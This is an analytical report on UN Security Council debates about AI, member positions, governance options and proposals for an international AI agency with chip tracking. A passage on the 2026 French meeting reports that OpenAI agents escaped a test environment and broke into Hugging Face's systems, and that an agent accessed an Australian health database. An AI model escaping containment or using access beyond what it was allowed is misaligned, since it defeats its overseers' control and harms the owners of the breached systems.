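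Ecuador was the only member to mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve human purposes. Its ambassador, Hernán Pérez Loose, asked how people could ensure that AI's discoveries would serve rather than destroy them, and compared this question with those that Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann faced. He also asked for a binding international framework, saying that ethical principles were "indispensable but not sufficient". Unlike Mozambique, Ecuador did not make its proposal conditional on new evidence. However, its main examples were about weapons, including a ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot sufficiently control.

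### Members concerned with rights

The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, objected to governments using AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". The dangers he listed were misinformation, bias, inequality, cyber operations and human rights abuses. He presented the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and invited other states to endorse an American declaration on responsible military AI.

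He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, but this is weak evidence about what the American government feared, because three days later the White House announced company commitments that included testing for biological risks and self-copying models. More likely, he left these subjects out because the speech was meant for other governments, especially China's, and the United States most wanted to criticise them for repression.

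Japan's minister shared the same concern for rights and promoted the Hiroshima Process. He wanted AI to be consistent with democratic values and human rights, and said it should not be "a tool for rulers". He thought AI would be more trustworthy if a wide range of people helped make its rules, and that the UN could bring them together.

Switzerland, Malta and Albania gave more attention to discrimination. The Swiss ambassador warned that AI trained on prejudiced or unrepresentative data would give the UN bad advice on keeping the peace. This was one of the few arguments that connected bias directly with the Council's work. For instance, a system that predicts violence from reports in one language might overlook threats to people who speak another. Malta raised discriminatory decisions by algorithms and the use of AI in policing. Albania also mentioned discrimination by race, sex, age or disability,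 but complained mainly about countries that spread false information and interfere in other countries' elections.

The UAE wanted to protect women, girls and people with disabilities from biased systems. It also argued for agreed international rules "before it is too late", but warned against overregulation, which could stifle research in emerging economies. These positions are compatible if the rules are few and flexible. The UAE's examples suggest which rules it had in mind. It asked for mechanisms to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and disinformation, but not for limits on developing advanced models.

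### Members concerned with weapons and peacekeeping

Brazil's ambassador read out an opening paragraph that ChatGPT had written and pointed out that it contained "conceptual imprecisions". He gave the most specific warning about weapons of mass destruction, saying that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. He also opposed any link between AI and nuclear weapons. Brazil nevertheless expected the largest effects of AI to come from peaceful uses and did not want the Council to dominate the discussion.

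Ghana compared military AI with the nuclear arms race, in which states try to cancel any advantage their rivals seek. It therefore suggested that states voluntarily notify each other about their AI-enabled systems and military policies to reduce the risk of unintended wars. This was one of the more practical ideas in the debate, because rivals could start exchanging information without agreeing on a ban. Ghana also raised concerns about terrorist groups in Africa experimenting with drones.

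Ghana said AI tools had helped bring peace to Libya, where the UN had used them to learn what people thought of various policies. It cited Libya's improved ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index. Many other things affect a country's ranking, so the improvement is weak evidence that the tools helped.

France stressed information warfare and gave examples from Mali, the Central African Republic and Russia's war against Ukraine. Gabon talked mostly about peacekeeping. It said drones and data analysis could help missions protect civilians, but the benefits would disappear when foreign troops left unless local people had learned to use and maintain the technology.

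Cleverly also spoke for Britain, and his speech was cautious for a government about to host a summit on AI safety. He said that AI could aid "the reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", but could also help to stop their spread. He wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He referred to accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield but did not mention autonomous weapons, an omission that UNA-UK noticed. He also left out the concept note's warning that more general AI could endanger humanity, though he did want companies to help "minimize the risks to humanity".

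### Russia's objection

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy said that too little was known about AI to treat it as a threat to peace. In the verbatim record, he called attempts to establish a general connection between the two "somewhat artificial". The Russian mission's English text, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, has "somewhat far-fetched".

In support, Polyanskiy read out an AI system's answer to his question on the subject. The answer began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" and then listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Polyanskiy concluded that the AI agreed with him, although its answer was nearly the opposite of his view. His better argument was that specialised UN groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, and that the Council would duplicate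 their work.

Polyanskiy then accused Western governments and companies of spying on users, tolerating hate speech against Russians and suppressing inconvenient information. Much of this was propaganda, but he also gave the most detailed account of the digital divide. In Europe, 89 percent of people had internet access, compared with 25 percent in low-income countries. A smartphone cost more than 40 percent of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and African users paid over three times the global average for mobile data. He took these figures from UN material, and they are important even though Russia used them against the West.

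### Which speakers raised which risks

The table below covers the three briefers and all fifteen members, in the order in which they spoke. A "yes" has a different rule in each column:

- **Extinction or loss of control:** the speaker treated human extinction, similar harm to humanity, or AI escaping human control as a danger that needs a response. Weapons do not count here.
- **Weapons and misuse:** the speaker raised dangers from military AI, or from deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, terrorism and disinformation. "WMD" means that the speaker also connected AI with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or with weapons of mass destruction in general.
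- **Rights:** the speaker named a harm such as discrimination, surveillance, censorship or loss of privacy, or asked for AI to respect human rights.
- **Development:** the speaker worried that poorer countries or communities would lack access to AI, its benefits or a say in its rules. Praise for AI as a help to development does not count.

| Speaker | Extinction or loss of control | Weapons and misuse | Rights | Development |
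|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Yes | Yes, WMD | Yes | Yes |
| Clark | – | Yes, WMD | Yes | – |
| Yi Zeng | Yes | Yes, WMD | – | – |
| United Kingdom | – | Yes, WMD | Yes | – |
| Japan | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mozambique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Brazil | – | Yes, WMD | Yes | – |
| Switzerland | – | Yes | Yes | – |
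| Ghana | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| France | – | Yes | – | – |
| Ecuador | Yes | Yes, WMD | Yes | Yes |
| Malta | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Gabon | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Albania | – | Yes, WMD | Yes | – |
| Russia | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total for the 15 members** | **3** | **15 (4 WMD)** | **13** | **6** |

Some of these marks are debatable. Japan asked whether people would have the self-discipline to control AI, but answered that they could. Albania mentioned warnings about the future of civilisation but called the people who gave them "more alarmist". Clark's point about unpredictable systems is close to loss of control, though his examples were subtler failures. In the last column, Gabon's point about local communities only just qualifies. Brazil and Ghana wanted all UN members to take part in the discussion, but neither specifically mentioned poorer countries.

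The table also records only whether a speaker raised a subject, so a single sentence counts as much as the theme of a whole speech. It marks Britain, Japan and Ghana under rights for stating general principles, and the other ten members for naming particular harms.

Subject to those limits, the counts show that concern about misuse and support for rights were widely shared. Every member raised misuse, including Russia, which blamed the West for it. That is unsurprising at a meeting about peace and security, but the support for rights is more notable because the meeting's title did not mention them.

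Extinction and loss of control came up much less often, with three members raising them. Counting weapons of mass destruction as a catastrophic risk too brings the number to six: Mozambique, China, Ecuador, Britain, Brazil and Albania. Only Ecuador raised both kinds of risk. A government can worry about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens without believing that AI might escape human control. The two fears call for different policies, because restricting access to a model might stop a terrorist but would not make the model easier to control.

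The three members that raised loss of control also had development concerns. This counts against the view, common in 2023, that existential risk preoccupied rich countries and technology companies and distracted from the needs of everyone else. Mozambique, one of the poorest countries present, saw no conflict between a possible treaty on existential risk and a fairer distribution of computing power and skills. However, three governments are a very small sample, and none of them spent most of its speech on extinction.

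None of the four G7 countries on the Council raised loss of control, unless Japan's remark counts, and none raised the concern that poorer countries might miss out on AI's benefits. Only Mozambique, the UAE, China, Ecuador, Gabon and Russia raised that second concern. Britain, the United States, France and Malta treated development mostly as a benefit of AI, and all four said AI could advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

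### How the press reported it

Most news reports on the debate did not mention extinction. *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, opened with China's warning that AI should not become a "runaway horse" (a "wild horse" in the official record) and the American warning about repression. The longer version in Global News, *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023), quoted Russia's doubts but left out Zeng's statement on extinction. VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered benefits, bias and misuse, but also left out Zeng's statement.

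The Associated Press led with Clark. According to its headline, an executive told the Council that nobody could trust big technology companies to guarantee safety. Clark's actual claim was weaker: governments should not leave the development of AI solely to companies. The story quoted Zeng on the limits of current AI and on machines that pretend to be human, but not on extinction. A reader would have thought that Clark was the more worried of the two experts.

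Fox News was an exception, as its report, *UN Security Council debates risks, benefits of AI* (Aitken, 2023), quoted Guterres on existential risks near the top. Other outlets selected material to suit their readers. China Daily (2023) put China's five principles ahead of the briefings, and IISD's article for people who work on development policy included sustainable development in its headline, *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*.

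Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence* led with the proposed UN watchdog and reported that most diplomats endorsed the idea of a global governing mechanism and international rules. Most members did want some kind of common rules, standards or framework, but the article overstated support for a governing mechanism. No member explicitly backed the new UN entity in its statement, and Russia opposed supranational oversight. The article was right that a binding resolution remained distant.

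### What the meeting produced

The Council passed no resolution, issued no agreed statement and set up no working group. Britain had not sought a formal outcome, and Security Council Report had written at the beginning of July that it expected none. Woodward had described the aim as hearing expert views and starting a discussion among the members (Lederer, 2023, *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence*). The meeting achieved this modest aim.

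The debate gave Guterres an audience for his advisory board and the 2026 deadline on autonomous weapons, and it gave Britain publicity for its summit. It also put on the official record China's concern about control of AI, which China accepted again that November when it joined the United States in signing the Bletchley Declaration. Britain might have secured China's signature without the July meeting, so the debate's contribution is hard to judge.

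The Council returned to AI in later years, and the experts became more direct about loss of control. In 2023, Clark had spoken of misuse and unpredictability. At a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named two major risks, misuse (including biological weapons) and AI advancing beyond its developers' ability to control it, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). China had asked in 2023 only that humans be able to press the pause button. At the 2026 meeting, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press it, in the wording of Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

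## Whether the Security Council is the right forum for AI

Of the Security Council's fifteen members, Brazil, Ghana and Russia questioned in the July 2023 debate whether the Council should be leading on AI, each for a different reason. Switzerland, Malta and Albania argued that it had a part to play.

### The securitisation objection

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Brazil's ambassador argued that it was "premature" to see AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, because it had developed mostly as a civilian technology and would have its largest effects in peaceful use. He warned members not to "overly securitize the topic", or treat it chiefly as a security matter, by concentrating discussion in the Council. Brazil preferred the General Assembly for long-term work because every state sits there.

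Brazil's premise about civilian use is true, but it does not exclude AI from the Council. The UN Charter deals with effects rather than technologies, as Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to peace, although nobody had used the virus as a weapon. The premise is still a good reason to handle most AI questions elsewhere, because the Council has nothing useful to offer on issues such as copyright or hiring software.

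The warning about securitisation is harder to test. If it were right, a Council debate should crowd out other concerns. Development got less attention than misuse in July 2023, but most members also raised rights, so the setting did not stop governments from discussing discrimination and surveillance.

Ghana objected that the wider UN membership had "an equal stake" in the rules. It added that limiting AI would be difficult without global consensus. Broad agreement matters for practical reasons as well as for fairness, since a developer could move to a country that had rejected the rules.

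Russia argued that the Council would duplicate the work of specialised bodies. It named the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a General Assembly working group on cybersecurity. Both were already doing the work Russia described. Russia's argument was weakest on catastrophic risk, because neither group was responsible for dealing with an AI system that helps a novice make a pathogen or one that escapes its developer's control.

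Switzerland replied that the Council had a responsibility to "proactively monitor" AI. Malta wanted it to play an "anticipatory role" and deal with threats promptly. Albania thought the Council could help promote standards for responsible state behaviour and assess risks.

Brazil wanted the Council to stay vigilant and respond to incidents involving AI, and Switzerland wanted it to follow the General Assembly's lead on the law. Their positions were close, and differed mainly on whether the Council should act before anything had gone wrong. Waiting may be tolerable with a disinformation campaign, which governments can answer after it begins, but it is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic. The case for the Council is therefore stronger the more weight one gives to catastrophic risk, while Brazil's case is strongest on rights and development.

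### What the Council could do in law

The easiest step for the Council is to hold a meeting. A presidential statement goes further, but it needs the agreement of all fifteen members and usually creates no legal duties. The Council can also adopt a resolution to recommend measures or, under Article 34 of the Charter, to investigate a situation that might cause friction between states. For example, if an AI agent built in one country broke into another country's hospital network, the Council could order an inquiry without first deciding who was responsible.

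To impose sanctions or authorise force, the Council must first make a finding under Article 39, for instance that a situation threatens the peace. This is a political judgement with no technical threshold. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, such as interrupting "means of communication". Some lawyers read that phrase as covering digital networks. If they are right, the Council could order states to cut a dangerous AI system off from the internet, though this would do little about copies running offline. It is less clear whether Article 42, which refers to action by air, sea or land forces, could also cover cyber operations.

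Governments have been reluctant to invoke these powers even for ordinary cyberattacks. Security Council Report reviewed letters in which states complained to the UN about such attacks and found that few explicitly invoked Article 39.

### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Council has made general law about dangerous technology before. In April 2004, after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, it unanimously adopted resolution 1540. Existing treaties mostly bound states, and members feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction through the gaps. The resolution requires every state to:

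- give no support to non-state actors trying to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them
- secure related materials and control their export

A committee of Council members reviews states' reports on what they have done. It cannot punish a state that has done little.

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the AI problem, because its ban on developing biological weapons applies whether a terrorist learns how to make them from a textbook or a chatbot. An AI version of the resolution would have to add controls on the AI systems themselves, which would require several things the Council lacks.

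To impose binding controls on AI, the Security Council would need to find, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that the spread of certain AI capabilities threatens the peace. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the Council's thinking on AI and Article 39 as underdeveloped. The Council would also have to define what it was controlling. When it adopted Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, it could rely on treaties and export lists that already named the dangerous materials. No such list exists for AI models, and the G7 never defined the "most advanced" AI systems covered by its Hiroshima Process.

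States would then need specific duties, such as requiring developers to test whether their models could help with weapons and to protect model weights from theft. Both are already voluntary actions in the G7 code, so a resolution could turn them into national law everywhere, though it might not make them much clearer. Resolution 1540 calls for "appropriate effective" laws and controls, and governments have had wide discretion over what that means. Finally, someone would have to check compliance, which for AI would take experts who can examine a model as well as read a government's report.

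Ghana's objection would also come up again. In 2004, India and Pakistan were among the states uneasy about fifteen governments legislating for the whole world. The objection would carry more weight with AI, because many more countries want to build and use it than want nuclear technology.

The veto would probably decide whether the Security Council is the right forum for AI. All five permanent members were recognised nuclear powers in 2004, and resolution 1540 left their arsenals alone while restricting people none of them wanted to see armed. A resolution against terrorist use of AI could appeal to them for the same reason. But rules against loss of control would have to restrict leading developers in the United States and China, and either government could veto them. Resolution 1540 is therefore a decent model for dealing with misuse but a poor one for keeping advanced AI under control.

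### The Council's later meetings

Council members have returned to AI several times since July 2023, usually because one government chose the subject for its presidency. The main meetings up to September 2026 were:

| Date | Convened by | Type and subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Albania and the UAE | Informal meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Formal briefing on AI |
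| 4 April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Informal meeting on safe and inclusive AI for peace |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | First open debate on AI, with non-members taking part |
| 23 September 2026 | France | High-level briefing on the safety risks of advanced AI |

According to a UN transcript, Guterres warned at the American meeting in 2024 that deepfakes could trigger diplomatic crises and that data centres' demand for energy, water and minerals was creating tension between states. These are security concerns, but far less severe than human extinction.

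South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the 2025 debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the questions for members, which covered responsible use, peacekeeping and "the most immediate risks posed by the misuse of AI". They did not mention loss of control, although Yoshua Bengio, one of the invited experts, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. Members also disagreed about whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

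Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control of AI (quoted in Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Two years earlier, the American representative had welcomed further Council discussion of when and how to act against misuse.

France's meeting in 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. It followed a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed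 that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Brazil had said in 2023 that the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI. By September 2026 such incidents had occurred, though none had come close to causing a war.

Bengio told members that the dangers were "real and imminent" and called for licensing of the most advanced AI. He also wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and a common system for reporting them. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate advanced models and verify compliance.

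Of the proposals, Amodei's narrow agreement is the closest to resolution 1540 and probably has the best chance of avoiding a veto. Bengio's licensing scheme would do more about loss of control, but it would require governments to restrict their own companies. The companies' support for common standards is welcome, but it requires little of them while no government is close to making those standards binding.

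According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued for Council involvement because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and some of that expertise can be used for harm. Kratsios answered that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents at around the same time, but without the Council.

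Catastrophic risk became a more common subject in these meetings. Neither France nor Britain raised loss of control in its 2023 statement. In 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and his British counterpart wanted better protection against AI accidents. Russia, which had called the link between AI and threats to peace artificial, now said that reducing the risks required ensuring human control first, though it still wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

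The change in agenda may not last. On 24 November 2026 the Council met again to discuss AI in targeting, drones and disinformation, the kinds of harm that had dominated its earlier meetings.

### What the Council has adopted

The Security Council had still not adopted a resolution on AI by March 2026, when Security Council Report reviewed its record. Since 2016 members had held 23 meetings specifically on technology, nearly two-thirds of them informal, and had agreed on one text devoted to the subject, a presidential statement of October 2024 on how scientific developments affect peace and security. In the statement, which Switzerland drafted, the Council promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. An early draft had applied this promise to peace operations, early warning and conflict prevention, but one member had those words removed. Attempts to have the Secretary-General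 report regularly on the subject also failed.

Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. In it, they committed to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern the technology. The statement was not a Council decision, since only four of the fifteen members supported it. News reports on the French meeting nine months later described proposals and disagreements, but no agreed text.

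AI may enter the Council's decisions more easily through subjects the Council already handles. Members have worked on technology longest in counter-terrorism, and in September 2026 they were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the talks had been tense, partly because of new wording on technology. This route suits terrorists' misuse of AI much better than loss of control over AI.

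The Council did not create the working group that Yi Zeng had proposed in 2023. The Center on International Cooperation found that the permanent members did not agree enough to support a dedicated body, and recommended regular briefings and better use of existing experts instead. Security Council Report suggested an informal expert group on technology, a modest version of Zeng's idea. Either approach would help members understand an AI incident before they had to respond to one.

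### The General Assembly route

The objectors' preferred forum has been more productive. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI by large majorities:

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159 | 2 | 5 |
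| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The Netherlands and South Korea drafted the military AI resolution. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), it affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. None of the four resolutions binds any government, but those on autonomous weapons led to a report and to consultations in New York open to all states, which answers Ghana's point about equal stakes.

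Russia voted against all four resolutions. It had told the Council in 2023 to leave these subjects to other bodies, so its votes suggest it objected to new rules as well as to the forum. The United States supported the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons but opposed the one in 2025, leaving two of the largest military powers outside the majority.

In September 2025 Guterres repeated to the Council his 2026 deadline for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025). The deadline was already unrealistic, because the CCW expert group was still working on possible elements of an instrument and had not agreed that it would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so one determined government can delay agreement. The General Assembly's resolution that December still referred to negotiations as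 a future step.

In late November 2026, there was still no treaty. Guterres told the Council on 24 November that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. States could negotiate a ban outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

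## The proposal for a United Nations AI agency

Binding rules on AI would need somebody to check that companies and governments obeyed them, and the Security Council has no staff who could examine an AI model. In 2023, first OpenAI and then Guterres supported creating a permanent international body that might do this checking.

### From OpenAI's proposal to Guterres's speech

The idea predated ChatGPT. In 2020, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would begin as a forum for policy debates and gain regulatory powers as support for it grew. The paper predicted that states would at first be reluctant to give up authority over matters close to national security, such as AI weapons.

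The best-known version came from OpenAI on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Its AI counterpart would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict releases. Before the agency existed, companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then require it. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, backed by the new agency.

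OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI system may say to individual countries. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, so the company was asking for strict rules on future products but not on the ones it already sold. The exemption was convenient for OpenAI but also practical, because inspectors who had to license every chatbot would have little time for the most dangerous systems.

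Guterres supported the idea of a UN AI agency in June, when he proposed a UN code of conduct for digital platforms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the UN's press release among the proposals for such a body. On 18 July, in his *Remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

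The entity he proposed would have had a much broader job than the one OpenAI proposed. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce present and future risks, and run whatever monitoring governments agreed on. It would also lend expertise to governments that had none and support research on AI for sustainable development. That breadth gave poorer countries a reason to support the proposal but left unclear which of the models the entity would follow.

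### What the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC do

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, a state declares its nuclear material and promises to keep it out of weapons, and inspectors verify that it has done so. The final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counts 182 states with such agreements, and notes that the threat of Security Council action backs the inspections. In return, the IAEA helps states use nuclear technology for energy, farming and medicine.

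ICAO sets safety and security standards, which national regulators apply to their own airlines and airports. Audits assess the regulators' performance. States can close their airspace to flights from a country that falls short, so governments have a strong commercial reason to comply. As the Advisory Body points out, this system lets a plane from New York land in Geneva without a new safety audit.

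The IPCC assesses published research on climate change for governments, and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It does not carry out inspections or set standards. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent assessment, using 14,000 papers. Governments and scientists go through the key documents line by line, which slows the work but makes it harder for a government to disown the result.

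Inspection is useful when governments have agreed on a limit and suspect each other of cheating. Common standards help when national rules are weak or conflict with each other, and a scientific panel helps when governments disagree about the facts. In July 2023 governments had not agreed on any limits for advanced AI and were still arguing about the facts, so an inspectorate would have had nothing to enforce. A panel could have started work at once, but governments can accept a panel's findings and do nothing about them.

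None of these bodies exists to protect people from discrimination or surveillance by their own government. Guterres had raised both problems in the same speech, but the bodies he cited as models were much better suited to catastrophic risk and, through the IAEA's technical help, to development concerns.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Guterres gave the Council three reasons AI would be hard to govern, and each is a problem for an agency modelled on the IAEA.

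The nuclear system works largely by keeping dangerous material away from those who do not have it, but powerful AI models were already widely available, and no inspector can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a serious objection to using an agency to prevent the misuse of existing models. It is a weaker objection to OpenAI's version, which covered future systems that nobody had yet built or released.

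Guterres also noted that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", which damages the analogy more than the other differences he listed. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft by comparing the amount of material in a store with the amount the state declared. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that developers can quickly change or hide software, which makes violations hard to detect even during an inspection of the developer.

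The third difference is that private companies lead AI development, whereas the IAEA makes its agreements with states, which control much of the world's nuclear material. But a government can order a company to admit inspectors, as governments already do with privately owned nuclear power stations. The greater difficulty is that officials may not understand what the company shows them. Guterres spoke of a "huge skills gap" around AI in governments.

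The Advisory Body also argued in 2024 that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, whereas "AI" covers a vast range of uses. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither. Nuclear inspectors know what counts as a violation, but governments have not agreed on how capable an AI model must be before it is too dangerous, so AI inspectors would first need a standard to check against.

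### Counting chips instead of models

Supporters of an agency have a good reply, which is to track the hardware. Developers train the most advanced models on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Unlike a file, this equipment is hard to move unnoticed. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way". Ho and colleagues noted that a small number of countries dominate both the chip supply chain and cloud computing, and that oversight of data centres might reveal large training runs. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, which shows that a few governments can influence the supply.

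In one possible tracking system, manufacturers would register each advanced chip, and the chip would report its location. The agency would compare those reports with sales records and data centres' declarations. An unexplained cluster of chips would trigger an inspection. Financial records could help find undeclared purchases, and whistleblowers could tell inspectors where to look.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists weaknesses in most of these steps. Tracking the chips' location requires agreement on manufacturing standards. Reporting through firmware, the software built into a chip, would be hard to set up and might make the chips slower or more expensive. Banking secrecy limits the use of financial records, and many purchases of AI equipment have an innocent explanation.

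These problems look solvable if the main chip-producing countries cooperate. Falling training costs are a more basic threat. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. An agency that inspected only training runs above $10 million would miss new models of that capability after two years. Lowering the threshold would require it to monitor many more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

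The estimates came from research on image recognition and chip prices, so they are only a rough guide to language models. They also combine improvements in chips and in algorithms, which would affect an agency differently. An agency that registers chips can see when they improve and adjust, but its register would not show when better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer calculations. The difficulty appears in OpenAI's own text, where the company observed that superintelligence was becoming cheaper to build every year and that more and more groups were trying to build it.

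Chip tracking remains useful even as training becomes more efficient, because the first developers to reach a new level of capability will probably still need very large training runs, which an agency could detect. That is the right time to watch if the main danger is that the world's most capable system escapes control. Against a terrorist with a cheap model, tracking offers perhaps a couple of years' warning before such a model becomes easy to train undetected.

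### Two academic designs from 2023

Ho and colleagues published their paper in July 2023. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio. They identified functions that international bodies might need to perform and grouped these into four possible institutions.

| Proposed body | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | IPCC | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
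| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Fast-changing technology; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous capabilities; lack of skills and infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to companies' models; taking safety researchers away from developers |

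The Governance Organization is the closest to what OpenAI and Guterres had in mind. Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could go further and check whether each country had adopted good rules and enforced them, or it could find and inspect large data centres. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to get states to accept. They might fear that a rival was secretly cheating, or that inspections would expose their own secrets. Automated monitoring might reduce the second fear. In earlier arms control talks, governments agreed on verification for chemical weapons with difficulty and failed to agree on it for biological weapons.

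Offering members access to advanced AI or computing power, perhaps through the Collaborative, could persuade states to join. Weak models would attract nobody, but sharing the most capable ones might spread the dangers that the Governance Organization was meant to control. The paper suggested excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or making membership conditional on following the rules.

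Membership size poses another problem. A few like-minded countries could agree on standards quickly but might then struggle to enlist others. The G7 had this difficulty with its code of conduct, which it opened to other governments only after finishing the text. Ho and colleagues did not claim to have found the best arrangement, and left open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones.

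A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) developed one approach in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or individual AI projects. A state would have to meet international standards for overseeing AI within its borders, as part of a system of standards, licensing and liability. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. It gives as models ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, which does similar work for shipping.

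States would enforce the standards through trade. According to the abstract of *International Governance of Civilian AI*, they could ban imports of goods whose "supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. For example, if a country lost its certificate for refusing to regulate its AI developers, and a carmaker elsewhere used one of those developers' models to design its cars, participating countries could refuse to import the cars. This would give the carmaker a reason to change its supplier and the developer a reason to ask its government for proper regulation.

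This arrangement is clever because the organisation would assess fewer than 200 states instead of thousands of companies, and would leave inspections to national regulators. But the lack of a trace is a problem here too, because customs officers cannot tell which model helped to design a car. Small countries could also hardly afford to carry out a threat to ban goods from the United States or China, the two countries whose certification would matter most. The design also leaves out military AI, although a dangerous system might well come from a military project.

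### Russia, the United States and countries that want access

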